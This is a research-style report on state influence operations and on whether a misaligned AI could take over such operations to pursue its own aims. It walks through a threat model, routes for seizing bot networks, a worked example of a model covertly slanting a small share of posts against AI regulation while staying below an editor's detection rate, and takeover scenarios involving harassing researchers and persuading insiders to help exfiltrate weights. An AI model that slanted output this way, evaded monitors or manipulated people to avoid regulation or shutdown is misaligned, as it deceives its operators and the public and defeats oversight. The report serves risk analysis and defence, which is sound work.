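# State influence operations as a ready-made channel for AI persuasion at scale

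## What state influence operations are and what is asked about them

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. Governments run such operations against foreign publics and their own citizens, mostly through social media accounts, websites and news outlets that seem to belong to somebody else. In *Industrialized Disinformation*, Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard (2021) found evidence in 81 countries of a government or political party manipulating opinion on social media. Operators have since begun using AI models, first to write posts and later to help build and run whole operations. This raises questions about how much AI adds to a state's power to persuade, and whether an AI system with its own aims could use the operations states have already built.

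### The vocabulary

Definitions of "influence operation" differ. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, includes any effort to manipulate public discourse in order to deceive people or sway them covertly, "typically while concealing" its origin or sponsor. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models will help with such operations, counts only a state's efforts to influence opinion in another state and does not require secrecy. Under that definition, foreign broadcasts by Russia's state broadcaster RT would qualify, but a government's use of fake Facebook supporters to influence its own citizens would not. The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign* treats openness about origin as one of three tests of whether an operation is acceptable, along with the quality of the content and what it calls on people to do.

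Concealment is the more useful marker of an influence operation for this report, because an audience that never knew who ran an account will not notice when someone else starts running it.

A persona is an invented identity under which an operator posts or writes. "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen, had a byline on 53 articles online, many of them on African news sites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found no credible evidence that Godsin exists and traced the author photo to the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

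A bot network is a set of accounts that one operator controls and runs wholly or partly with software. In Honduras, several public institutions, including the national television station, set up automated accounts that all traced back to a single range of internet addresses. The word "bot" can mislead, because Bradshaw and colleagues found accounts run by people in more countries (79) than automated accounts (57).

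Audience-targeting data are the records an operator uses to decide whom to address and how, such as voter rolls, census tables or scraped profiles. According to Anthropic, a Turkish firm loaded census and electoral data for all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies into a platform that sorted voters by race and religion.

Influence-as-a-service is the trade name for influence operations sold by private firms. The Archimedes Group, an Israeli company, ran such campaigns across Africa, Latin America and South East Asia before platforms and journalists exposed it.

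Much of what outsiders know comes from takedown reports, in which a platform or an AI developer publicly describes an operation it found and removed. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) is an early example from an AI developer and covers five operations: two from Russia, one each from China and Iran, and one by a commercial company in Israel. These reports are slanted because they contain only what the company caught and chose to publish. A social media platform usually first sees an operation once its posts are circulating, while an AI developer may see the planning and drafting. Anthropic concedes that it can't see what happens after the material goes live.

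Taken together, the accounts, websites, targeting data, software, staff and media outlets make up what the following sections call the apparatus.

### Who does what

State influence operations usually have four layers. A state client sets the aims, a contractor or agency turns them into a plan, operators run the accounts and websites, and state media or real influencers carry the message to people the fake accounts would not reach.

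The best-documented case is Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that copied Western news sites. In the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent describes how it worked, relying partly on a contractor's meeting notes. These are allegations that have not been tested at trial. Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff in the Russian Presidential Administration, headed the campaign. Ilya Gambashidze, head of the public relations firm Social Design Agency, took notes on at least 20 of the administration's meetings between April 2022 and April 2023. The notes record Kiriyenko approving some themes and sending others back for more work. At a meeting in July 2022, the group dropped a plan for five countries and decided to concentrate on Germany.

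The Social Design Agency and a sister technology company, Structura, then built the copies. One, at washingtonpost.pm, reproduced the Washington Post's design and ran pro-Russian articles under a real reporter's name and photograph. A separate organisation, ANO Dialog, created new outlets that posed as independent media. Search engines generally did not list the copied sites, so readers had to reach them through links. Fake profiles of ordinary Americans and Europeans posted those links in comment threads. The contractors also bought social media advertisements to bring in more traffic and, according to the Justice Department, used "influencers" worldwide.

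Other states run their operations without contractors. Leaked documents from Venezuela, cited by Bradshaw and colleagues, describe a military structure in which one person could manage 23 accounts and a brigade of 500 could manage as many as 11,500. Tajikistan's education ministry assigned teachers and university professors to troll the government's critics. Who distributes the material also varies. Influencers helped spread it in 51 countries, and among the operations Anthropic found, those that used state radio or television to distribute their material reached the most real people.

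Of the four layers, only the client needs to care what the message is. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The sites took different political sides for different audiences, apparently according to who was paying, but Anthropic could not establish who the customers were. A contractor's staff may well not know who the client is, or may know only the account that sends the instructions. This is one reason to ask what would happen if the instructions came from somewhere else.

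### From hand-run accounts to language models

Modern state influence operations became widely known through the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg. According to the Justice Department's 2018 *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, it employed hundreds of people in departments for graphics, search-engine optimisation, information technology and finance. By July 2016, more than 80 of them targeted the United States. They opened hundreds of accounts as invented Americans or under stolen identities, bought political advertisements, and paid real Americans who did not know whom they were dealing with. After the presidential election, they organised one rally for the winner and one against him in New York on the same day. Prosecutors did not allege that any of this altered the election result.

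All of it took labour. Somebody had to write each post in passable English and remember which American they were supposed to be.

The agency was already a private company. Its funder, Yevgeniy Prigozhin, controlled the Concord firms, which held Russian government contracts. Contracting of this sort then spread well beyond Russia. Bradshaw and colleagues found private firms running manipulation campaigns for political clients in 9 countries in 2017, 21 in 2018, 25 in 2019 and 48 in 2020. They counted more than 65 such firms since 2018 and almost $60 million in contracts since 2009, a sum they suspect is far too low. Their count relies largely on press reports, so some of the rise probably reflects journalists paying more attention, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold increase in three years.

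AI played almost no part at that stage. The 2020 inventory included few deepfakes used for political deception, and the most common use of the technology was to generate faces for fake profiles. Chatbots that write fluent text came into general use in 2023. By May 2024, OpenAI had described five operations that used its models for tasks such as writing comments in several languages, translating articles, inventing names and biographies for accounts, and debugging code. All five also used older material, such as hand-written posts and copied memes. Some operators carelessly published the model's refusal messages on their own websites.

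Two years later, operators were also using the models for office work. Anthropic found operators using Claude to produce target databases, doctrine manuals and scoring systems for ranking their own staff. Operators also still pose as Americans. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that posed as Americans of various backgrounds to campaign against new data centres.

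Spending has also grown, though it is unclear by how much. The Internet Research Agency and its sister companies had a yearly budget in the millions of dollars. According to research that *InfoOps Bench* cites, recent leaks suggest that Russia spends hundreds of millions a year, but that figure covers the country's whole digital influence ecosystem.

### The Breakout Scale

Takedown reports often rate an operation's reach on a scale from Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020). Nimmo, then director of investigations at the network-analysis firm Graphika, wanted researchers to be able to apply the scale as soon as they found an operation, using only what anyone can observe. It is therefore based on how many platforms and communities the material has reached and who has picked it up.

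| Category | How far the operation has got |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Out of social media altogether, with mainstream media amplifying it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

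The categories do not track audience size very well. OpenAI put one campaign, which defended an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina, at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had run some of its articles. The campaign's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and a typical post drew fewer than ten reactions. According to Nimmo's summary, a call for violence is enough to put a campaign in the top category, whether or not anybody acts on it.

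Raters also depart slightly from Nimmo's definitions. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Category Two for operations that post on several platforms without breaking out into "authentic communities", meaning groups of real users, but Nimmo's wording for that category doesn't include this test. Category Two ratings from different companies are roughly equivalent, but a one-category difference between two raters is weak evidence of a real difference.

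The Breakout Scale lets analysts rate an operation without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people it targets, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains. This makes it practical, but a high rating doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous test of influence is to compare what people did with what they would probably have done if nobody had intervened. Almost no takedown report can meet that standard.

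The scale can also underrate operations. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits operations that aim to go viral but not those that don't seek wide exposure. In 2025 Anthropic banned an operator who used Claude to run over a hundred accounts for paying clients, and called for new measures of relationship building and gradual entry into a community. An operation that talked at length with a few thousand well-chosen people might never be rated above Category One. If AI's main advantage turns out to be patient conversation, low ratings will be less reassuring.

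### A state using AI, and an AI using a state's apparatus

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment can arise because developers train a model by adjusting it repeatedly until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and what it learns may score well without being what they wanted. For example, a model that people rate for helpfulness might learn to please the raters, which is nearly the same as being helpful until pleasing them requires something unhelpful. With advanced systems, the worry is that the gap between learned and intended aims could be large and stay hidden during testing, and that the system could be skilled enough to act on the aims it learned.

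A model that writes propaganda because a ministry asked for it is being misused, not misaligned in this sense, because it is doing what its user wants against its developer's rules. Refusing a user is not misalignment either. When Claude declined to name real people as militants for a Russian operator in the Central African Republic, it frustrated its user but did what Anthropic had intended. Automation alone does not make a model misaligned. One operator in Bangladesh set up a fake-news pipeline that ran with very little supervision, but the aims were the operator's throughout.

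An AI using a state's apparatus for its own aims would be a different kind of event. Suppose a contractor has a model run a thousand accounts day to day, and the model starts adding messages that serve an aim the contractor never set. The contractor would stop this if anyone noticed. The model would not need to build a following or gather voter data, because the contractor has already done so. This could happen only if several conditions held at once, the first being that the model had such an aim.

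This report considers the possibility that an AI could take charge of a state influence operation, but most of the evidence concerns states using AI. Anthropic attributes the influence operations in its 2026 report to people and organisations, from state propaganda bodies to advertising firms. Some of this evidence still applies. An AI running a fake network would be limited, much as a ministry is, by how long the network survives, how many people see it and how far its messages change their views. Researchers cannot tell from records of operators' requests whether a model would ever try to take charge of its own accord, so they have to test the models themselves.

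## The argument that a misaligned AI could use the apparatus, and the case against it

The argument begins with a model that already has an aim its developers did not intend, and asks whether a state's influence operation would help the model pursue it. Five conditions have to hold:

1. Access: the AI gets hold of the apparatus, or of something equivalent.
2. Control: it can bend the output to its own aim without anyone stopping it.
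3. Reach: real people see the output.
4. Effect: seeing it changes what those people think or do.
5. Payoff: the change helps the AI gain or keep power.

If each of the five conditions had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, all five would hold about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). At 80% each, all five would hold about 33% of the time. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the arithmetic only shows how someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. It also doesn't account for an AI that fails by one route and tries another.

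The conditions also conflict, because a model that alters its messages only slightly will be hard to catch but will have little influence on anyone.

*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* sets out the prerequisites for AI takeover attempts in general, and assumes that an AI would try only if it saw some realistic chance of success. Slanting propaganda is a smaller step than attempting a takeover. A model might try it with a lower chance of success, since a contractor who found a few odd posts would probably blame a bug.

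### Four routes to access

| Route | What the AI needs | Does a state have to have built something? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside job: the model already works for the operation | An operator who gives it work | Yes |
| Break-in: it takes over accounts, servers or software | Hacking skill, and owners who don't notice | Yes, itself or through a contractor |
| Hire: it pays a contractor | Money, and a way to pay without revealing what it is | Not directly, though government contracts helped the trade grow |
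| Copy: it builds its own network by the same methods | Accounts, computing power and time | No |

A misaligned AI would have to do the least if it acted from inside an existing influence operation. Operators already give models drafting, translation and planning work, so the model would not have to escape or steal anything.

Breaking into an operation takes more skill, and the operation's staff may later notice posts they didn't write. A break-in would work best against a network that its owners had abandoned or left almost entirely to software.

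It seems too easy to hire an influence operation. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which private sellers offer anything from inflated popularity figures to full influence operations, at very low prices. Clients are often anonymous, so an AI with money could buy these services without revealing what it is.

Copying the apparatus doesn't require a state. Schroeder and colleagues expect that one operator could run thousands of AI personas, and they note that openly released models make it easier to start.

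The claim that states have prepared the way for a misaligned AI therefore rests on the inside job and the break-in, with some support from the hire. How much the claim matters depends on what a state's apparatus has that a newly built copy of it would lack. A state may have old accounts that its operators spent months or years making look authentic before language models existed. It may also hold voter records that can't be scraped from the web, or own a television station. A government is also unlikely to prosecute its own contractor.

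### A model that slants 100 posts a day

A hypothetical agency runs 1,000 fake accounts for a ministry that wants readers to blame a neighbouring country for high food prices. A language model writes five posts a day for each account, 5,000 in all. The model also has its own aim of keeping governments from restricting systems like itself, and it promotes that aim in 2% of the posts, or 100 a day. For example, a post complaining about the price of bread might add that the same useless officials now want to regulate AI.

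Access holds from the start, because the agency gave the model the job.

Control is harder, because a model that writes each post in a separate session, with no memory of the others, can't plan a campaign. The slant has to come either from a tendency that every copy of the model shares or from an agent that keeps notes and gives the other copies their assignments. An agent could do much more, such as slanting only the posts from accounts with the most followers, but its notes would be evidence of the plan, whereas a shared tendency leaves no plan to find.

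Suppose an editor at the agency reads 50 posts a day, picked at random. On average, one of them will carry the slant, but the editor may not recognise it. If *s* is the share of posts with the slant and *r* is the chance that the editor sees a slanted post as more than clumsy writing, the editor will have to read 1/(*s* × *r*) posts on average to catch one. When *r* is one half, that means 100 posts, or two days. When *r* is 2%, it means 2,500 posts, or 50 days, and even then the editor may delete the post and move on.

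Others could notice the slant too, though most would be looking for something else. The ministry sees summaries, which the same model may well have drafted. A platform looks for accounts that act together, and it would remove the slanted posts along with the rest. Outside investigators would probably assume that the ministry had ordered the lines about AI. Only the agency, and the model's developer if the model runs on the developer's servers, can compare what the operator asked for with what the model wrote. A developer who found the operation would ban the customer, which would end the slant even if nobody had noticed it. If the agency runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer cannot monitor how it is used.

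If 20 real people see each post, the slanted posts collect 2,000 views a day, or 60,000 a month. The number of people reached is probably much smaller, because a few heavy users tend to account for most of the views. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Twitter posts of Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016.

If one view in 1,000 changes somebody's opinion about AI rules, a month's work changes the opinions of 60 people, some of them only until the following week. Sixty people scattered across a country won't stop a law, so the argument fails at the payoff step.

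The argument might still hold if the model chose a different target. The same 100 posts a day could all go to the one official drafting the AI bill, who would receive 3,000 hostile replies a month, each in different words and apparently from a different citizen. The model would then only need to make that official give up, which doesn't require a large audience or a change in public opinion. But even the crudest keyword count would reveal 100 posts a day about someone the ministry's instructions never mention. Unless nobody checks, the model can therefore escape notice only by spreading its slant so thinly that it achieves almost nothing.

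Whether anyone checks depends partly on how many models the agency uses. With three unrelated models sharing the work equally, a slant in one of them affects about 33 posts a day instead of 100. Staff can also give all three the same instructions and see which one's posts keep mentioning AI regulation.

Using a second, unrelated model to check the first would help more, because it could read all 5,000 posts and flag anything outside the brief. Even if it recognised only 2% of the slanted posts, it would flag two a day, while the human editor catches one every 50 days. Staff would still have to sort those two from the false alarms.

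It matters a great deal that the checker is unrelated to the writer. Developers sometimes train one model on another's output, and a checker that shares the writer's tendency may pass its posts. Agents that read each other's work could also grow more alike. Schroeder and colleagues warn that the norms of a group of agents may shift suddenly, and that the agents may abandon their designers' constraints. Such a shift could spread one model's slant to the rest, even if it served nobody's aim.

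The reverse case, in which 50 agencies in a dozen countries all use the same popular model, is more worrying. The same unintended tendency would affect all of their operations, and each agency would see only its own share of the effects.

### What the published arguments claim

Some writers on AI risk worry about persuasion without assuming any misaligned AI. They expect governments, campaigns and ideological movements to use AI to study audiences, filter news feeds, run chatbots and coach human persuaders during conversations. Small improvements could add up, since a message that spreads 10% better than its rival in each round of sharing will have 2.6 times as many copies after ten rounds. They also expect movements to use these tools to keep their own members loyal, and a society split into a few sealed-off camps would be worse at noticing and fixing any danger, including danger from AI.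 In this scenario people damage their own society, which is a reason to worry about the apparatus but not to expect an AI to take it over.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) starts closer to the sceptics and thinks people probably exaggerate the effects of existing persuasion on social media. Barnes argues that our ancestors faced plenty of manipulation and had good reason to resist it, so there should be few easy ways for a stranger to change someone's important decisions in a short exchange.

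On this account, a shortage of personal attention limits persuasion. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, but no campaign can supply every voter with a charismatic friend. An AI could come close. Barnes imagined a companion bot that, after some months, would influence a person's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. Barnes gave a 30% chance that such a bot would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. Barnes put the chance at 15% for an avatar that could persuade half of the people who talked to it to trust it above other sources for the next few days. Barnes called these figures "very made-up".

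The year's gap matters to the argument about the apparatus. Once an AI can plan at a superhuman level, Barnes expects manipulation to be just one of several ways it might gain power. Before then, persuasion could be important by itself, because a model can learn it from short conversations with quick feedback. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay people for 30 million ten-minute chats with a model in training. A working influence operation already collects some of this feedback through replies and clicks.

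Barnes estimated that persuasion, taken as a separate problem, was perhaps a tenth as serious as the standard ways alignment might fail. But Barnes also suggested that about a quarter of disasters resembling alignment failure would involve society-wide persuasion.

The Science paper by Schroeder and colleagues has 22 authors, among them Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on superintelligence. It is about AI swarms, meaning groups of AI agents that:

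- keep lasting identities and memories
- coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond
- need little human oversight
- can work across several platforms

Older bot networks mostly repeated the same message on a schedule, which made them fairly easy to detect. A swarm could join a community, learn its slang and make it seem that many independent people agree. According to the paper, these harms depend on how platforms design their feeds and what their business models reward.

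In the paper, the danger comes from people who deploy swarms, so the paper isn't evidence that an AI would deploy one for itself. It adds to the argument by describing an operation that runs without much supervision. Anyone who builds a swarm this way has given up most of the checks that protected the invented agency. There's no editor reading 50 posts a day, and the agents are supposed to change their content, so a change no longer looks suspicious.

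### What propaganda does in takeover stories

Writers who describe an AI takeover in detail often include propaganda, usually in a supporting role.

The fullest treatment is Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. An AI called Clippy steals cryptocurrency, finds a flaw in the Linux operating system and installs itself on about a billion devices. Its copies then attack the researchers analysing the outbreak on social media. Each copy can write a reply every second, so it can keep 3,600 people busy by answering each about once an hour. The copies also forge offensive comments in the researchers' names, and employers fire people over them. When some people suspect a coordinated attack, others dismiss the idea as an excuse and blame bored teenagers. The AI starts radicalising everybody else only after it has dealt with the experts.

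The AI in this story has to keep people confused for a few days while it trains a more powerful successor. It doesn't need to convince anyone of its point of view. It builds its network from hacked devices and never uses a state's apparatus.

AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of rapid AI progress, comes closer to describing a state that hosts a misaligned AI. In the scenario's August 2027, American defence officials ask what would happen if an AI could run propaganda campaigns better than intelligence agencies can. A smaller group plans for an AI that escapes control. The agencies most fear that it would ally with a foreign adversary in return for protection. If an AI made such a deal, its hosts might hand over their influence operations, so it would not have to infiltrate them.

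Shorter accounts are vaguer. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes an AI that combines communication, social engineering and long-term planning as one of many possible routes to a takeover, but does not mention bot networks. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the most obvious people to persuade are the heads of AI companies, who tend to expect good things from AI and are fond of what they have built. An AI that could persuade a few of them would have little use for 1,000 fake accounts.

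None of these scenarios has an AI quietly take over an existing state bot network. This may be an oversight, since most people who think about AI takeover know more about AI than about propaganda. It may also be that an AI able to carry out the rest of a takeover wouldn't need such a network.

### Objections and replies

More than a billion people now use chatbots, and a misaligned chatbot could speak to them directly, without a state influence operation. People also trust their assistants more than they trust strangers on social media. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have good reasons to believe a capable AI, which makes a salesman the wrong comparison. The main question is whether people will notice when something is wrong.

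Defenders of the argument can reply that chatbots are watched. A developer can test its chatbot before release, read the logs and retrain it, and users and journalists complain in public when it behaves strangely. An agency that runs fake accounts tries to keep outsiders away. A chatbot also can't make it look as though many other people agree with it. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, and bot networks are built to fake those peers. Still, if the aim is to change many minds one at a time, this objection looks right. The apparatus is the smaller channel, and its remaining advantages are secrecy and the ability to fake a crowd.

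A second problem is that a capable AI could build its own network, as Clippy does. An AI that can take over a billion devices has little to gain from a ministry's aging accounts. So the argument applies mainly to a weaker AI, one that can write convincing posts but can't break into computers across the world or pay for its own servers. Barnes's expectation that persuasion might arrive before long-range planning gives some reason to think there could be a period when AI is at this level, though it may be short. A weaker AI is also less likely to have a stable aim of its own, or to hide one successfully, so its control of the apparatus is most doubtful in the period when the apparatus would be most useful to it.

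There is also evidence that propaganda rarely changes minds. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that demand, not supply, limits the spread of misinformation. False stories are already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. Most are read by a small group of active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions. Producing more stories wouldn't give people more time to read them. Better quality wouldn't help much either, because AI would have to improve the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation.

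Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, add that the predicted flood of effective AI propaganda did not come in the 2024 elections. They also cite a review of 40 field experiments on ordinary campaigning, which put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. In another study they cite, campaigners showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Repeating a claim helps it less than laboratory studies suggest, because the effect disappears when people distrust the source.

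Sceptics also expect people to adapt. Well-known people already get many messages from strangers who want something, and they ignore nearly all of them. Platforms could charge for accounts or demand proof of identity, and users would put up with this if the alternative were a feed full of bots. Anyone who found out that a friend of a year was a company's chatbot would probably never buy from that company again, so operators who think ahead may decide that false friendship isn't worth the risk. A misaligned AI has less of a reputation to lose, though people would be angry at its host.

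This is the most damaging objection, but it has three gaps. First, most of the evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive news media, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge, while many states target people who have neither. Second, the evidence mostly concerns messages that people see briefly and can't answer. Third, Simon, Altay and Mercier use a footnote to set aside the possibility that chatbots posing as people might form relationships at scale, calling it "entirely speculative". Barnes considers that case the most promising for a persuader and cites Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot whose "Virtual Lover" service reportedly had two to three million users. Those users knew they were talking to software, so the example shows that people will grow attached to a bot, but not that a hidden bot could exploit that attachment. Experiments have since measured how far conversation with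 AI changes opinions.

If the cost of reaching people is the bottleneck, as Simon, Altay and Mercier maintain, then an AI that can already write as much as it needs still lacks distribution. A state that owns broadcasters and employs thousands of people to spread its messages has that distribution. The sceptics' case is therefore strong against the idea that AI will flood the world with effective propaganda, but weaker against the idea that an AI would benefit from taking over somebody else's outlets.

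The last objection is that states would resist losing control, as they have before. Barnes recounts that in 2017 two chatbots in China, Microsoft's XiaoBing and Turing Robot's BabyQ, criticized the Communist Party. The companies took both down and modified them. A government that reacts this quickly to a chatbot's remarks would be unlikely to tolerate a propaganda system with its own agenda.

But those chatbots said the wrong thing in public, to users who could repeat it. The invented agency's model does what the ministry wants 98% of the time, and nobody in the ministry would be offended by the other 2%. States are good at finding the kinds of disloyalty they know to look for, such as criticism of the leader or sympathy for an enemy. A remark against AI regulation is neither, and some governments would agree with it. The official who cares most about the message may also be two firms removed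 from the software, while the people closest to it want to keep the contract and may prefer not to report a fault.

Even so, a state that uses a misaligned AI in its influence operations can cancel the contract or switch models when the results become odd, without knowing why they did. The AI would keep its position only as long as the humans around it were satisfied.

### Payoffs that need few converts

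The objection from weak effects assumes that the AI has to convince a large part of the public. Several of the benefits an AI might seek don't require that.

A misaligned AI could use the apparatus to silence critics. Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms that direct abuse at politicians, journalists, academics or whistleblowers, with each persona adjusting to how the target responds. The target may leave public life before anyone establishes that the crowd is artificial. Few people could recognise a misaligned AI and explain it to others, and many of them have public accounts. Gwern's story depends on this. But a harassed researcher still has colleagues and an employer who may know what's going on, and the harassment might convince them that the research was important.

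Dividing opponents is also easier than converting them. People who already dislike each other need little encouragement, and the operator can provide it to both sides. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm could make agreement between communities harder by telling each its own version of events. They add that some operators may welcome exposure, since the news that many accounts were fake leaves people unsure about all the others. If so, a takedown doesn't entirely undo the operation's effects. An AI that wanted to prevent a common response to itself would benefit from general distrust nearly as much as from support. But distrust would be hard to direct, and a public that trusts nothing online might also stop trusting AI.

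An AI might also want to delay regulation, and a little pressure is often enough to make a legislature postpone a difficult bill. In Barnes's most pessimistic ten-year forecast, companies facing unwelcome rules use their companion bots to change public opinion, and users come to feel sorry for a companion that "is afraid of getting modified or shut down". The companies direct the bots in that forecast, but a model with an interest in avoiding modification could make the same appeal unprompted. Fake accounts would be less moving than a companion, but they could make a bill look unpopular, and a legislator with no good polling on the subject might believe them.

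For some uses of the apparatus, a misaligned AI would need to persuade only one person. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* treats influence over people as a step toward other dangers, such as an AI copying its own parameters out of its developer's control. Such a plan may require someone to open a door or ignore an alarm. A state's apparatus could help by supplying records and ready-made personas. A persona with a job history and several years of posts is more credible than one created yesterday. This use is closer to espionage than to propaganda, and the measurements of advertising effects have little bearing on it.

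Posts can also influence other AI models, because developers train language models on text from the web. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of rarely visited sites, apparently so that web crawlers will collect them as training text. A misaligned model inside such a network could add its own material to what later models learn from. This influence would not depend on scarce human attention, but a small share of slanted articles might not survive a developer's filtering.

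The benefit that most clearly depends on a state is being able to hide behind one. If investigators uncovered the invented agency, they would find a ministry's contract, a payroll and instructions about food prices. They would correctly conclude that the ministry ran the operation and would have no reason to keep looking. If an AI built its own network, the network would have no obvious owner, so it would seem much stranger and attract more attention.

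If a state discovered that a misaligned AI was using its influence operation, it would have to admit to the operation to warn other countries, and they might not believe the explanation. It would probably replace the model and tell nobody. That would end the problem at one agency, but others using the same model would not find out about it.

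## Leaked and seized records of how the apparatus is built

How much a misaligned AI could take over depends on what states have built. Outsiders usually have to guess this from the posts that influence operations publish. In four cases they can see more, because investigators seized files, insiders or hackers leaked them, or a salesman demonstrated the product to undercover reporters.

### Meliorator: 968 accounts and one control panel

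In 2022 managers at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, wanted to spread its material beyond television. According to the Justice Department, a deputy editor-in-chief led the development of software that could create and run fake social media accounts. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, set up a "private intelligence organization" with the Kremlin's approval and money. RT employees joined it, and several members could use the software. In July 2024 US authorities announced that they had searched 968 of the operation's accounts on X and seized two internet domains. CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?* notes that the work had by then been under way for two years.

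The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), a joint advisory with American, Dutch and Canadian agencies, describes software called Meliorator, which operators ran from a control panel called Brigadir. One tab held "souls", the invented identities. The operator chose a type of person, and the software filled in any details left blank, including the persona's location, biography and politics. Another tab held "thoughts", the actions that one soul or a whole group could take, such as posting, liking, sharing or commenting. A second program, Taras, carried them out.

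There were three types of persona. Those with full profiles did most of the posting, and those with almost empty profiles added likes. The third and most convincing type used data collected from the web instead of generated details. These personas gathered followers and repeated what other accounts had said.

AI did less here than the announcements suggest. The agencies describe the profile photos as AI-generated, but they name Faker as the tool that supplied the photos and biographies. Faker is a free programming library that fills databases with made-up names and addresses without using AI. The advisory also says Meliorator fitted its messages to each type of persona, but three of the four posts that the Justice Department gives as examples were videos of Vladimir Putin. The software could answer private messages but generally didn't, because someone would then have had to keep up the conversation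 in real time, which a current language model could do easily.

Meliorator worked only on X, though its code contained references to Facebook and Instagram. One of the accounts cited in the FBI's court filing had 23 followers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*. X suspended many of the accounts before the government acted and the rest afterward. An AI that took over Meliorator in the spring of 2024 would have had a convenient control panel and a small audience for a few months.

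### AIMS: fake people for hire

Team Jorge, a group of Israeli contractors, sold the use of a similar system to anyone who could pay. In 2022, three journalists posed as consultants whose client wanted to delay an election in Africa and secretly filmed the sales meetings. Forbidden Stories, a network that coordinates investigations across newsrooms, published the results with The Guardian, Haaretz, Radio France and others in February 2023.

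The group's leader, a former special forces operative named Tal Hanan, demonstrated a program called Advanced Impact Media Solutions, or AIMS. Hanan said it controlled more than 30,000 fake profiles on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other services. Some had Amazon accounts, credit cards and bitcoin wallets, which made them look like people with lives outside politics. The program could write posts from a few keywords, but Hanan's team still chose the targets and planned the campaigns. The team also offered to carry out hacks and plant news stories. Hanan quoted the reporters €6 million to €15 million to interfere in an election.

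The reporters then tested AIMS by asking for a demonstration, and its accounts spread a false rumour that Emmanuel, an emu famous on TikTok, had died. The reporters also followed accounts linked to AIMS and found its work in about 20 countries, mostly in commercial disputes. Meta removed some of the accounts after the reporters shared a sample, and connected them to an Israeli firm it had banned in 2019.

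So the product was real, but nobody has confirmed Hanan's claim that he worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns and won 27 of them. Hanan denied any wrongdoing.

### GoLaxy: profiles of the people to be persuaded

GoLaxy, a Beijing company with nearly 1,000 employees, collects data about people an operation might target. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institution, founded it. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes this as a common pattern, in which the academy develops researchers and spins off companies that sell the technology to state bodies.

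In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that an employee angry about pay and working conditions had apparently leaked them. Goldstein and Brett Benson, a political scientist who reads Mandarin, have since published the documents as an archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*.

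The documents describe a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. It was supposed to collect posts, profile the people who wrote them, track shifts in opinion and write replies to arguments that Beijing dislikes. If the figures are right, GoLaxy collected 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese app WeChat, four million posts from X and only 10,000 from Facebook, a very small share of what is posted there.

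GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. It also said it tracked more than 2,000 American political and public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. The documents don't show whether a profile contained a psychological portrait or little more than a public biography and some recent posts.

The personas most alarmed the Vanderbilt researchers. Goldstein used to sort people into groups by 10 or 20 traits, such as age, region and politics. Goldstein and Benson understood the documents to mean that GoLaxy planned to fit a persona to a single target and have it adapt as the conversation went on. They wrote that such propaganda was already "operational". New York Times reporters read the same documents but could not tell whether GoPro had ever generated and distributed propaganda automatically.

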